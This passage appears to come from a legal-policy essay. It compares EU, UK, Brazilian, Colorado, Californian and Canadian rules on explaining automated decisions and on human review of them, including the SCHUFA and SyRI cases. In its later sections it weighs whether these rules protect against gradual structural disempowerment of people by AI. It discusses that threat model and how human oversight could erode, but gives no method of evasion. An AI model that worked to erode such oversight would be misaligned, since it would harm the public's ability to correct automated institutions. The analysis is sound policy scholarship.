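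The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives a person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making worked and of its result. The judges inferred the right mostly from its purpose. People who don't understand the reasons for a decision cannot usefully express a view on it or contest it, as Article 22(3) entitles them to do. The content of the explanation follows from the same purpose:

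- It must describe the procedure and principles that the controller *actually* applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how.
- It must be concise, intelligible and easy to access. Handing over a complex formula does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed account of every step.
- The complexity of the processing does not excuse the controller from explaining it.
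- For profiling like D&B's, a court may find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

The expert's list was therefore partly misguided, because a customer cannot do much with a formula. The judges ruled that, if the national court confirmed that the two scores differed, D&B had to explain how it had reached the result of the actual profiling.

Trade secrecy can limit the right but does not automatically override it. A controller that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the allegedly protected information to the competent authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule wherever it would compromise a business secret, and the judges held that the GDPR precludes such an exclusion.

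For the woman refused a loan because of someone else's debts, it would be enough to learn that she would have received it without the three unpaid debts on her file.

Such an explanation holds the model fixed and varies the person's details. A farmer can learn from it that €5,000 more in annual income would have secured the loan, but may not learn that another of the bank's models had cut the budget for farms that month. The farmer might argue that the cut was part of the logic. The CJEU said in its reasoning that "logic" can concern the use of personal data "and other data", but its formal answer refers only to the personal data of the person concerned, so the argument is uncertain. A farm run as a company could not make the argument at all, because the GDPR protects natural persons. Each explanation also goes to one person, and Article 15 does not oblige anyone to publish the explanations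 together. Applicants could pool theirs voluntarily, perhaps through a farmers' union, and might discover the pattern that way.

The judgment may help collective control more through its effect on institutions. Because a controller cannot use complexity as an excuse, it must remain able to say what its system actually does. A banking sector that keeps this ability for fifteen years is easier to correct than one that has lost it. However, the GDPR requires the explanation to be intelligible to the recipient. It does not require any bank employee to understand the model, and software could write the explanations.

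CK's case also gives some idea of how the right works against an unwilling company. The judgment in Luxembourg came more than five years after an Austrian court first ruled in her favour, and in the meantime her main obstacle was a public authority.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The newer right covers decisions that people help make. The European Commission's official consolidated text of *Article 86* entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" if several conditions hold.

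The first is that the deployer must have taken the decision "on the basis of" the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The word "solely" does not appear, so the article covers a recruiter who reads an AI ranking and then chooses whom to interview. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, summarises the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on the output, but that word is not in the article either. The right does not cover high-risk products such as medical devices, because they are classified as high-risk by a route other than Annex III. Nor does it cover a listed system that its provider has exempted under Article 6(3) as posing no significant risk. An applicant can therefore lose the right to an explanation because a provider assessed its own system too optimistically, unless the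 system profiles people.

The article also excludes critical infrastructure, such as the systems that keep a water supply running. The exclusion makes sense for a right that concerns decisions about one person, since a failed pump affects a whole town. But it leaves out one of the areas where society depends most on automated systems. The article still covers the annex's entry on democratic processes, though this does little for voters in general, because a system that sways how people vote makes no decision about any of them.

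The required effect on the person has an objective part and a subjective part. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, in words almost identical to the GDPR's, and these must be effects that the affected people "consider to have an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights". This most naturally means that a deployer cannot refuse an explanation by insisting that the decision did no harm, though a court might still require the person's view to be plausible. The Commission's summary above the article leaves out the person's view and refers only to decisions that significantly affect those interests, but it carries a notice that it has no legal force.

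The deployer then has to explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A rejected job applicant might learn that the system ranked 400 people, that the recruiter read only the top 20 files, and that she came 210th because of a gap in her employment. The explanation of the system's role is the most useful part for assessing human control, because it would show her how much a person had to do with the outcome, which the GDPR's explanation of the logic need not reveal.

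Article 86 of the AI Act has no counterpart to the GDPR's rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. BEUC argues that the explanation should equip people to complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, for instance about a lack of effective human oversight. It also argues that the reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* should apply to Article 86. This is supported by the word "meaningful", which appears in both laws, but the CJEU derived much of the GDPR explanation's content from the right to contest the decision, which Article 86 does not offer. BEUC also recommends guidelines that go beyond the text, under which deployers would explain decisions without a request and give reasons quickly when they refuse.

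Article 86 of the AI Act could leave a gap like the one SCHUFA closed, because it is written for cases where the company using the system also takes the decision. If a credit agency runs the model and a bank buys only the score, the agency uses the system without deciding on the loan, and the bank decides without clearly using the system. A court could close this gap too by interpreting Article 86 according to its purpose. Whether or not it does, OQ's route through the GDPR remains open if the bank draws strongly on the score.

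Article 86(2) allows EU or national law to restrict the right, and Article 86(3) applies it "only to the extent that" no other EU provision grants the same right. BEUC reads this to mean that Article 86 does not apply if the GDPR's explanation does. The words "to the extent" could also mean that Article 86 still supplies whatever the GDPR explanation lacks, such as an account of the system's role. Under either reading, the GDPR matters mostly for decisions made without real human involvement, and Article 86 for the rest.

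### Whether Article 86 already applies

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules but did not name all of them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* says the delay to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems covers Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, among the remedies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), a chart of the new dates, confirms that the Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, except for provisions with their own dates. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's note, concludes that obligations the amendments do not specifically address keep their original date. On that basis, Article 86 has applied for two months.

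A deployer could reasonably reply, however, that the right depends on a "high-risk AI system", and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of the postponed chapter. Until those rules apply, arguably no system is legally high-risk, so the right covers none. The person seeking the explanation would respond that Article 86 refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III", that the list already exists, and that legislators who postponed three named sections could easily have included the remedies. The deployer's reading fits the Act's scheme slightly better, because the exemption under Article 6(3) is also on hold and nobody can yet be sure which listed systems will be exempt. The point is open, and a cautious deployer would answer requests now.

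A person who suspects from an explanation that the AI Act has been breached may have nowhere to complain. A Future of Privacy Forum review this summer found that several member states had yet to appoint their authorities under the Act, and only a few had notified the Commission of a single point of contact.

### The two regimes compared

| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
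| Whom it covers | Natural persons whose data the controller processes | Any affected person subject to the decision |
| What triggers the duty | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which a third party draws strongly. The prohibition applies without a complaint; the explanation under Article 15 requires a request. | A decision based on the output of a high-risk Annex III system, critical infrastructure excepted, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers adverse to health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only so far as other EU law gives no such right. |
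| What the person can obtain | An intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied; human intervention, a hearing and a way to contest the decision | A clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements |
| Who must provide it | The controller, which can be a credit agency | The deployer that took the decision |
| Since when | 2018 | 2 August 2026 on the general timetable; arguably only from 2 December 2027 |

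## Comparable rules outside the EU

Lawmakers in many countries used Article 22 of the GDPR as a model for their own rules on automated decisions. The UK and Brazil followed it most closely, while Canada, Colorado and California drew more on their own administrative and consumer law. The five sets of rules differ mainly in when a person has to be involved. In the UK, Brazil and Colorado, people can ask for a review of an automated decision they dislike. Californians can opt out of automated decisions beforehand, unless the business offers them an appeal instead. In Canada's federal departments, a person must make the final decision whenever a system's expected impact is high enough, whether or not anybody objects.

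### The UK's permission with safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR as national law when it left the EU. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of that law with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework that relies on safeguards.

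A UK bank therefore no longer has to fit its automated refusals into one of three exceptions. It can refuse 10,000 loan applications a day by machine, on almost any lawful ground for using the data, if it informs applicants about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

Two bans remain. The first covers significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. It does not apply if the person explicitly consents, or if the decision has a basis in contract or law and the processing serves a substantial public interest. The second applies when the controller relies on a new legal ground for using data, meant for purposes such as detecting crime and protecting vulnerable people.

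The new text defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". European regulators and courts had to read that meaning into the word "solely". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The Secretary of State (the responsible minister) can declare by regulation that a particular arrangement does or does not count as meaningful involvement, if both Houses of Parliament approve. A minister could use this power to decide whether a nine-second check of each refusal counts. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened a consultation on its guidance on 31 March 2026.

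Separate rules cover the police and the intelligence services. The police may withhold the usual safeguards where, for example, telling a suspect about a decision would damage an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This is the only case in which the UK's new rules require a person to reconsider a decision without a request, and they do so because a suspect who doesn't know about the decision cannot complain. For the intelligence services, the restriction does not apply to a decision if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence" it. A process in which an officer could intervene but never does would seem to meet that condition.

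### Brazil's vetoed human reviewer

Article 20 of Brazil's general data protection law of 2018 lets people request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, including decisions that profile them as borrowers, consumers or workers. It binds public bodies as well as firms. The version Congress first passed required a natural person to carry out the review, but President Michel Temer removed that requirement by a provisional measure in December 2018.

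Congress restored a weaker version in 2019, under which the national data protection authority would have regulated human review according to a company's size and the volume of data it handled. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the clause that July, and Congress did not override him. He argued in his veto message that human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would harm credit-risk analysis and the supply of consumer credit, with effects on inflation and monetary policy.

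After the veto, Article 20 arguably lets a bank satisfy a review request by running the application through a second model. That review could still catch the mismatched debts in the refused loan, so the right has some value to the borrower, but it does nothing to keep lending staff employed. The controller must also explain its criteria and procedures on request, subject to trade secrets. If it withholds them on that ground, the authority may audit the system for discrimination.

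In December 2024, Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill with a right to human review for high-risk systems and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

### Colorado's AI Act and its replacement

Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive state AI laws in the United States in May 2024. The Act was to take effect in February 2026, but legislators later moved the date to 30 June, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Elon Musk's company x.AI challenged the Act in court, and *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a replacement bill entered the Senate on 1 May, passed there by 34 votes to 1, and passed its final vote in the House on 9 May by 57 to 6. The governor signed the bill on 14 May.

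The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) says x.AI's lawsuit could delay it. In July the National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) still gave the January date. The repeal of the 2024 Act also takes effect only in January. On a literal reading, the old duties therefore began on 30 June and will last six months, although DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes the replacement as coming before the old Act's effective date.

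The new law covers technology that "materially influences" a decision about a person's access to education, work, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential government services. This test is broader than the GDPR's "solely" standard because a score counts if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, even when an employee makes the decision. Companies must give notice that they use such technology. They must also describe the decision and the technology's role in it within 30 days of an adverse outcome. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and request human review.

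Colorado's definition of that review is the most demanding of the five. The reviewer must be trained for the task, have authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence, and have enough information to understand the output and the main factors behind it. The definition also requires that the reviewer "does not default to the system output", which goes further than the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias.

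But the company owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 Act had required human review on appeal "if technically feasible", so the limit now depends on what a company can afford rather than what is technically possible. If human reviews become more expensive relative to automated decisions, a company will find it easier to argue that it owes none. DLA Piper notes that the new law also drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. That duty applied without an individual's request, so its removal leaves more of the work of challenging discrimination to people who have already lost a job or a loan.

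It is unclear how far the law binds the state itself. It covers public benefits, but it places its duties on "a person doing business in Colorado", a phrase that doesn't fit a benefits office well. A clause that lets some educational bodies comply through "any applicable district complaint or appeal process" suggests that legislators expected the law to cover at least public school districts. Many insurers and health-care organisations already subject to other rules are exempt from most of the law.

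Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation that looks correctable. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year on enforcement actions and correction periods. The report does not have to include how many people asked for review or how often a reviewer changed the result, although those figures would give the public a better idea of how much human judgement remains.

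### California's opt-out

The California Privacy Protection Agency finished its regulations on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. As adopted, they give businesses that use the technology for significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment or health care until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations bind for-profit businesses above certain size thresholds, not public agencies. The privacy statute behind them also exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law, so the regulations probably exclude much ordinary bank lending.

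An early draft covered technology that substantially facilitated human decisions, but the final text covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces them. A business can therefore avoid the rules by involving a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. This gives businesses some incentive to keep competent people involved, but only while those people cost less than compliance.

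A business that does automate must tell people beforehand, explain the technology on request, and let them opt out. An opt-out could require more human work than a right of review. If one applicant in ten opts out, the business needs another way to decide a tenth of its cases from the start, and in practice that will often mean people. However, the business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Some hiring, admissions and pay decisions are also excepted. Most businesses will presumably choose the appeal because it needs fewer staff, and California's rules would then work much like Colorado's.

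### Canada's required human decision

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in 2019. The Treasury Board is a committee of ministers that sets rules for the federal administration. The directive is an internal policy, so ministers can change it without legislation, and it does not bind firms. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers about 97 federal institutions. It does not cover the armed forces, national security systems, or the tax agency, which is excluded because of its own statute. Departments can also apply to a review board for exceptions.

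The duties begin when a department uses an automated system to make or help make an administrative decision, such as whether to grant a permit or admit someone to the country, even if nobody complains. The directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision and the system only supplies a score or a summary. It covers businesses as well as individuals, so it would cover a farm run as a company, which has no claim under the GDPR. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) extended it to internal uses such as hiring and performance management.

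Before a system goes live, the department completes a questionnaire that assigns it one of four impact levels. At Levels I and II the system may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision, and people must also be involved at specified points earlier in the process. The AI Act almost never reserves decisions for people in this way. Some European law, notably in Germany and Spain, also limits automated administration.

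Much therefore depends on the scoring, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains. There are 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Level III starts at 51 per cent of the maximum risk score. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, its risk score is reduced by 15 per cent. For example, a project with 98 risk points scores 58 per cent, which puts it in Level III. The deduction, which good consultation and data checks can help earn, lowers this to 49 per cent and moves the project to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the decision. Departments are also instructed to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they do not know the correct one, so ignorance about a system can lower its level too.

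Other parts of the directive come closer to collective control than any of the AI Act's oversight rules do. The directive's stated objective includes reducing risks to "Canadian society", and its questionnaire covers the rights and economic interests of communities as well as individuals. Departments must publish the questionnaire results. The head of the department must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board must approve a Level IV system, so a committee of elected ministers decides whether departments can use the most consequential systems.

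The version of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making that took effect in April 2023 also required plans for continuing higher-impact services if the automated system became unavailable. This requirement is relevant to the problem of a bank whose overseer can stop the model but cannot lend without it. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of later amendments, removed the requirement, perhaps because general security policy already covered it. The draft kept the human final decision and would also require departments to document each time a person overrides a system and use those records to correct problems. The government adopted amendments on 24 June 2025, which its *Progress on AI in government* describes as strengthening senior accountability, testing and monitoring. The scoring guidance, updated in May 2026, still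 lists the extent of human involvement among the requirements that increase with the impact level.

### Complaints and required decisions

| Rule | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Must a person take the decision? | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | The controller | A solely automated significant decision; human intervention follows a request | No, apart from bans on some solely automated decisions | State and firms | In force since 5 February 2026 |
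| Brazil, Article 20 | The controller | A request from someone whom a solely automated decision affects | No, and the reviewer need not be a person | State and firms | Human-reviewer clause vetoed in 2019 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | The deployer | Technology that materially influences a decision; human review follows an adverse outcome and a request | No; review only where commercially reasonable | Firms; public bodies unclear | Due to start 1 January 2027, subject to a lawsuit |
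| California, 2025 regulations | The business using the technology | Technology that replaces human decisions; the person opts out or appeals | No | Larger firms | In effect since 1 January 2026; compliance due by 1 January 2027 |
| Canada, federal directive | The senior official responsible for the programme | Use of an automated system in an administrative decision; no request needed | Yes, at Levels III and IV | Most federal institutions, not firms | In force since 2019; last amended June 2025 |

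None of these texts mentions structural disempowerment, so what follows applies the hypothesis to them. Suppose a public agency decides 10,000 benefit claims a day, and a careful human decision takes ten minutes. If an AI system decides the claims and one claimant in a hundred asks for a review, the agency needs two or three reviewers. If a person must decide every claim, it needs more than 200 people. Only in the second case would the agency have to stop paying benefits if these staff resigned, and implicit alignment rests on this kind of dependence on people.

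A duty to review complaints also requires fewer staff as the system improves, because fewer people have reason to object. If a person must decide every claim, staffing depends on the number of claims, however accurate the machine becomes. The first agency's reviewers would also learn less from their work. Claimants rarely dispute payments they should not have received, and Colorado grants review only after an adverse outcome, so the reviewers would see contested refusals and almost no ordinary cases. After some years they might be poor judges of whether the policy as a whole was working.

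This advantage is smaller than it appears from the staffing figures. The Canadian directive does not set a minimum time for each decision, and a department could meet its wording with a few officers who approve whatever the system recommends. Requiring a human decision may also make claimants wait longer without getting them a better answer. Rights of complaint also apply to private lenders and employers, which the Canadian directive does not cover.

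The directive also doesn't cover the decisions that would matter most in the lending example. The guide on its scope excludes systems that support policy decisions and only invites departments to comply voluntarily. A person would have to decide a farm-support application that reached Level III, but no such requirement would apply to a model that worked out how much support each region should get.

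## The case that the existing rules are enough

None of these laws, read article by article, clearly covers a model that calculates how much support each farming region should get. Defenders of the laws could answer in two ways. Optimists would say that courts read statutes for their purpose, and that the European rules read this way already protect collective human control. Sceptics would accept that there is a gap but say legislators were right to leave it, because nobody has shown that structural disempowerment is likely enough to justify a law. Lawyers have seldom argued either position in these terms, so the support for both comes from statutes and judgments on narrower questions.

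### Democracy among the AI Act's purposes

Optimists argue that Article 1 of the AI Act counts democracy among the fundamental rights the Act protects, so human oversight, which aims to protect those rights, should protect democracy too. That would include collective control, since a public that can no longer direct its credit system, for example, has lost some of its democracy.

The Act's focus on single systems and natural persons suggests a narrower aim, but Annex III also lists systems that influence how people vote, and such a system may not wrong any particular voter. If legislators thought its risks were risks to fundamental rights, they must have meant "fundamental rights" to cover some harm to people collectively. A sceptical judge could still take "democracy" to mean the political rights in the EU Charter, such as voting in European elections, which a lending model does not affect.

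The CJEU's way of interpreting the law could also support the view that the existing rules are enough. In SCHUFA, the court treated a credit score as a decision because a narrower reading would have left a gap in protection. The same approach could strengthen the requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system. A court could hold that nobody effectively oversees a scoring model once the bank has lost the staff who could lend without it, so the bank would have to keep such staff.

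That argument might succeed for a scoring model, but not for the models that divide lending between farms, housing and manufacturers, because those are probably not high-risk. The Commission would first have to add them to the list of high-risk systems because they threaten fundamental rights. If fundamental rights include democracy, the public's loss of control over where credit goes could be a reason to add them. No court has tested any of this, and a bank's lawyer could also appeal to the law's purpose, since Article 1 promotes the uptake of AI as well.

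### A ban that creates a need for people

Article 22 of the GDPR gives the optimist a stronger argument, because it affects implicit alignment, the influence people have because institutions need them. Its prohibition binds lenders, insurers, employers and public offices, whereas Canada's required human decision binds only federal departments. Unless an exception applies, an organisation has to employ people who really decide and are competent to disagree with the machine. Across an economy, that could be many people. They would know how their institutions reach decisions and could object or resign, so their employers would have to take some account of their views. The rule would therefore preserve some implicit alignment, even though legislators did not intend it to.

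Companies would need human reviewers only as long as the law required them, but that may be enough. Companies need auditors partly because statutes require audits, and auditors still have influence. The argument assumes that human reviewers exercise judgement, which is open to doubt, and that the exceptions to Article 22 stay narrow.

Duties to train overseers and to give reasons could also support collective control by obliging institutions to keep people who understand what their systems do. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) quotes a related opinion from the advisory division of the Dutch Council of State, which said that if an official cannot tell why a self-learning system has found a link, the public authority cannot properly justify a decision that relies on it. On this view, a duty to give reasons limits which systems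 an institution can adopt, whether or not anyone later complains.

### What one refused loan changed in Germany

Optimists also say that one person's case can change a whole system. Credit scoring is a good test of this, because several years have passed since the woman known as OQ won her case at the CJEU in 2023.

OQ's own victory came later and was modest. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, a trade-press account, reports that she applied for a €5,000 loan in July 2018 and was refused. SCHUFA had given the lender a score of 85.96 per cent, which the lender classed as a "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA held no negative payment entries on her. On 19 November 2025, more than seven years after the refusal, the administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled that SCHUFA had to explain that score, rank the data by influence and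 show how changes in them would alter the result. SCHUFA could keep its formulas secret. The court let the data protection commissioner choose how to enforce the ruling and allowed an appeal.

The effects on everyone else are larger. In April 2025 SCHUFA announced a new score that replaces more than 250 possible factors with twelve criteria. Each criterion has a published number of points, so people can work out their own score. SCHUFA, which holds data on more than 68 million people, switched to the new method on 17 March 2026, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. This supports the argument about duties to give reasons, because SCHUFA had defended its old method as a trade secret and now uses one that a loan officer, a journalist or a member of parliament can read and criticise. OQ's case probably contributed, but it is hard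 to say how much. A 2024 bill in the Bundestag, the German parliament, cites both the CJEU's judgment and an earlier promise by the governing coalition to look at transparency in credit scoring.

That bill proposed a new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, and it did not become law. In April 2026 the governing parties added a section with the same number to a bill on consumer credit. The Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) gives the text that parliament passed on 17 April. It takes effect on 20 November 2026, and its main rules are these:

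- Scores may not use sensitive data, age, sex, name, address, data from social networks, or payments into and out of bank accounts. They may not concern minors.
- A credit agency may count an unpaid debt only in certain cases, for instance after a court judgment, or after two written reminders and a warning if the debtor has not disputed it.
- Whoever creates a score must, on request, disclose the data and criteria used, the weighting of the most influential ones, how meaningful the score is, and who received it.
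- The person can contest a decision based on a score, put her own view, and have a human being decide.

In return, the section removes the Article 22(1) right not to be subject to a solely automated decision wherever someone creates or uses such scores. The wording covers predictions of a person's behaviour that feed into a decision about any contract with them, not only credit, so an insurer or a landlord may be able to rely on it.

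The result for collective control is mixed. A parliament decided which facts about people may affect their access to credit, and its decision binds every lender, including those that nobody has sued. This is a real example of what Kulveit and colleagues call explicit alignment. But the same statute ends the prohibition that was supposed to keep human judgement necessary. After November, a German lender can let a score decide, as long as a person is available for those who object. It would be unfair to blame OQ's case for reducing human involvement, since lenders already relied heavily on scores. The new right to a human decision is also wider than the GDPR's in one respect, because its wording does not require the first decision to have been solely automated.

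Affected groups stated their views on the scoring section. In Germany's lobby register, SCHUFA's entry *Umsetzung der Transparenzanforderungen gewährleisten* (2024) describes the 2024 draft as creating a secure legal framework. Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, welcomed the aim of legal certainty but objected to the complete ban on address and account data. The consumer federation's report, vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), calls the section the first comprehensive statutory basis for scoring. It is harder to tell how closely members of parliament examined it. The legal affairs committee's report, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), shows the governing parties carrying the bill against the opposition two days before the final vote. But the package also included subsidies for electric cars, so the votes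 are weak evidence of members' views on scoring.

Other people who challenge a score may fail. A court dismissed one scoring claim, holding that a person has no right to learn an algorithm's logic where Article 22 does not apply (Gesetze Bayern, 2025, Bavaria's legal database). Whether it applies can depend on how heavily a lender relied on the score, which an applicant usually can't see. Within days of the CJEU's judgment, Hoffmann (2023) noted in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“* that it left open how anyone would prove that reliance.

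### The Dutch case that stopped a system

The Dutch courts went further than the German ones and stopped a system altogether. SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) allowed the Minister of Social Affairs to link seventeen categories of data from municipalities, benefits agencies, the tax administration and other bodies and search them for signs of fraud. People received points for each indicator they matched, with more for improbable ones, and anyone who reached a cut-off could be named in a "risk report" as worth investigating. The government kept the indicators secret so that people could not adapt their behaviour. By the time of the trial, it had used SyRI only in what officials called problem districts.

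On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect because it breached the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The State had argued that SyRI was a simple decision tree, but the court said it could not check this. IAPP's *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* describes the ruling as one of the first to strike down a welfare-fraud detection system on privacy grounds. In April 2020 the government announced that it did not plan to appeal, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands*.

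The SyRI judgment relied very little on Article 22 of the GDPR. The claimants argued that a risk report was an automated decision without meaningful human involvement. The court agreed that a report significantly affected the person it named, but declined to decide whether it met the GDPR's definition, because the answer made no difference under Article 8 of the Convention. The GDPR's general principles, such as transparency and data minimisation, did help the court to interpret the Convention. The judgment is therefore good evidence that European law as a whole can stop such a system, but much weaker evidence that rules on oversight and explanation can. SyRI had some human oversight, since analysts checked its results for false positives, but the court found this insufficient because the method of making the final selection was not public.

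The SyRI case also concerned more than one person. Two writers were among the claimants, but the court turned them away because they could not show a concrete link between their own lives and SyRI's data. It admitted organisations that defend privacy and civil rights, which Dutch law allows to sue in the general interest. The SyRI case does better than OQ's on the trigger test because no one had to find a victim first, but that is due to the Dutch rules on collective actions. The judges also looked beyond the people with risk reports. They accepted that weak privacy protection makes citizens less willing to give the state their data, and they criticised the lack of any independent review of a project as a whole before it started.

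But the judgment left the government considerable freedom. The court accepted the aim of fighting fraud, agreed that the state should use new technology for it, and did not regard risk profiles as unlawful in themselves. It upheld the provision that lets the agencies share data, and refused to order the state to disclose its risk models or destroy the data. A successor to SyRI with published indicators and an independent reviewer might well be lawful, even if the officials running it no longer knew how to look for fraud without it.

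### Whether the threat is solid enough to legislate against

A sceptic would see no defect in this, because courts and parliaments were dealing with harms they could describe. For example, the Hague court decided whether SyRI met a pressing social need by relying on figures that the claimants had not contested, including €153 million of social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion of welfare fraud. A parliament that reserved lending decisions for people would also restrict the freedom of banks and of customers who prefer a quick answer, but it could put no comparable figure on the harm it was preventing.

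The sceptic can also say that a claim of permanent loss needs more support than most claims do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats a gradual loss of agency as a separate route to disempowerment that need not involve a catastrophe. The paper requires any argument about existential risk to explain how people's options "become permanently unavailable". Evidence that institutions depend more on AI each year does not show that the loss would be permanent, because institutions have sometimes reversed a dependence once it became a nuisance.

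*Why do we need social singularity?* by Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences raises the most detailed doubts. It criticises Kulveit and colleagues, along with a 2025 scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which smaller AI harms accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička's main complaint is that he finds only feedback loops that make things worse in both accounts, as when firms that replace workers gain more money to lobby with. Real societies also push back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, rural rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America bargained and went on strike for rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička thinks resistance to AI could become stronger than this, because many of the workers it displaces are skilled professionals who may be better able to organise.

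He also expects countries to diverge. The EU may absorb job losses better than others because of its traditions of workers' rights and social security, and China's government can control deployment directly, so he doubts that disempowerment would be global and permanent. People also react to what they expect to happen. A sound bank can fail because enough depositors believe it will. A warning about AI could instead prevent the outcome it predicts, by provoking protests and laws. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such anticipation becomes strong enough to redirect the technology, possibly before the predicted capabilities arrive.

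Jedlička draws no conclusion about legislation, so the sceptic must infer one. If the future can branch in many directions, a statute designed for one of them may be useless in the others, and early choices are hard to undo. Jedlička cites Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, a political decision that settled the dispute over railway gauges and had lasting technical and financial consequences. A law that reserved lending decisions for people could similarly remain in place after the reasons for it had gone. Rules against wrongful refusals would help borrowers in any of these futures.

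### The best reply to the sceptic

The main weakness in the sceptic's argument is that societies push back largely through law. Jedlička expects hostile political blocs to form if governments do not deal with job losses and exclusion through "redistribution, protected roles, or other institutional measures". The resistance that makes disempowerment less likely therefore includes some of the legislation that the sceptic opposes, and a parliament that did nothing because it expected society to correct itself would remove part of that resistance.

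The historical examples also come from economies that needed human work. A strike hurts employers because they need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI removes that need. Screenwriters had leverage in 2023 because studios could not yet do without them. Jedlička himself says that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. His best answer would be that people can act on what they expect to happen while they still have leverage. Much then depends on whether people organise resistance before institutions stop needing them, and neither side has good evidence about that yet.

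Jedlička's other concessions also weaken the sceptic's case. He allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them, and that some pathways may end in the kind of disempowerment they describe. He compares the risks of AI with those of fossil fuels, which became clear only once societies depended on the fuels. Societies have escaped earlier technological traps, but this reassures him only a little, because AI that outperforms people could disrupt their capacity to correct mistakes.

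European law does not always require proof of harm. Nobody proved in court that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. The judges found a risk that it would, and they could not assess whether the government had dealt with that risk because the model was secret. The Commission's fears in 1990, which led to the predecessor of Article 22, also came long before anyone could have measured a loss of influence.

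*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also gives the sceptic's opponents a useful piece of bookkeeping. In simplified notation, it divides the total risk of an existential outcome into two parts:

P(E) = p(1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Here E is the existential outcome, C is a specified catastrophe, p is the probability of C, and Q is the chance of avoiding E if C happens. Laws that prevent catastrophes reduce p. If they reduced p to zero, the last term would be the entire risk. The formula does not determine the size of that term, so it shows only that success in preventing sudden disasters is not evidence of safety from a gradual loss of control.

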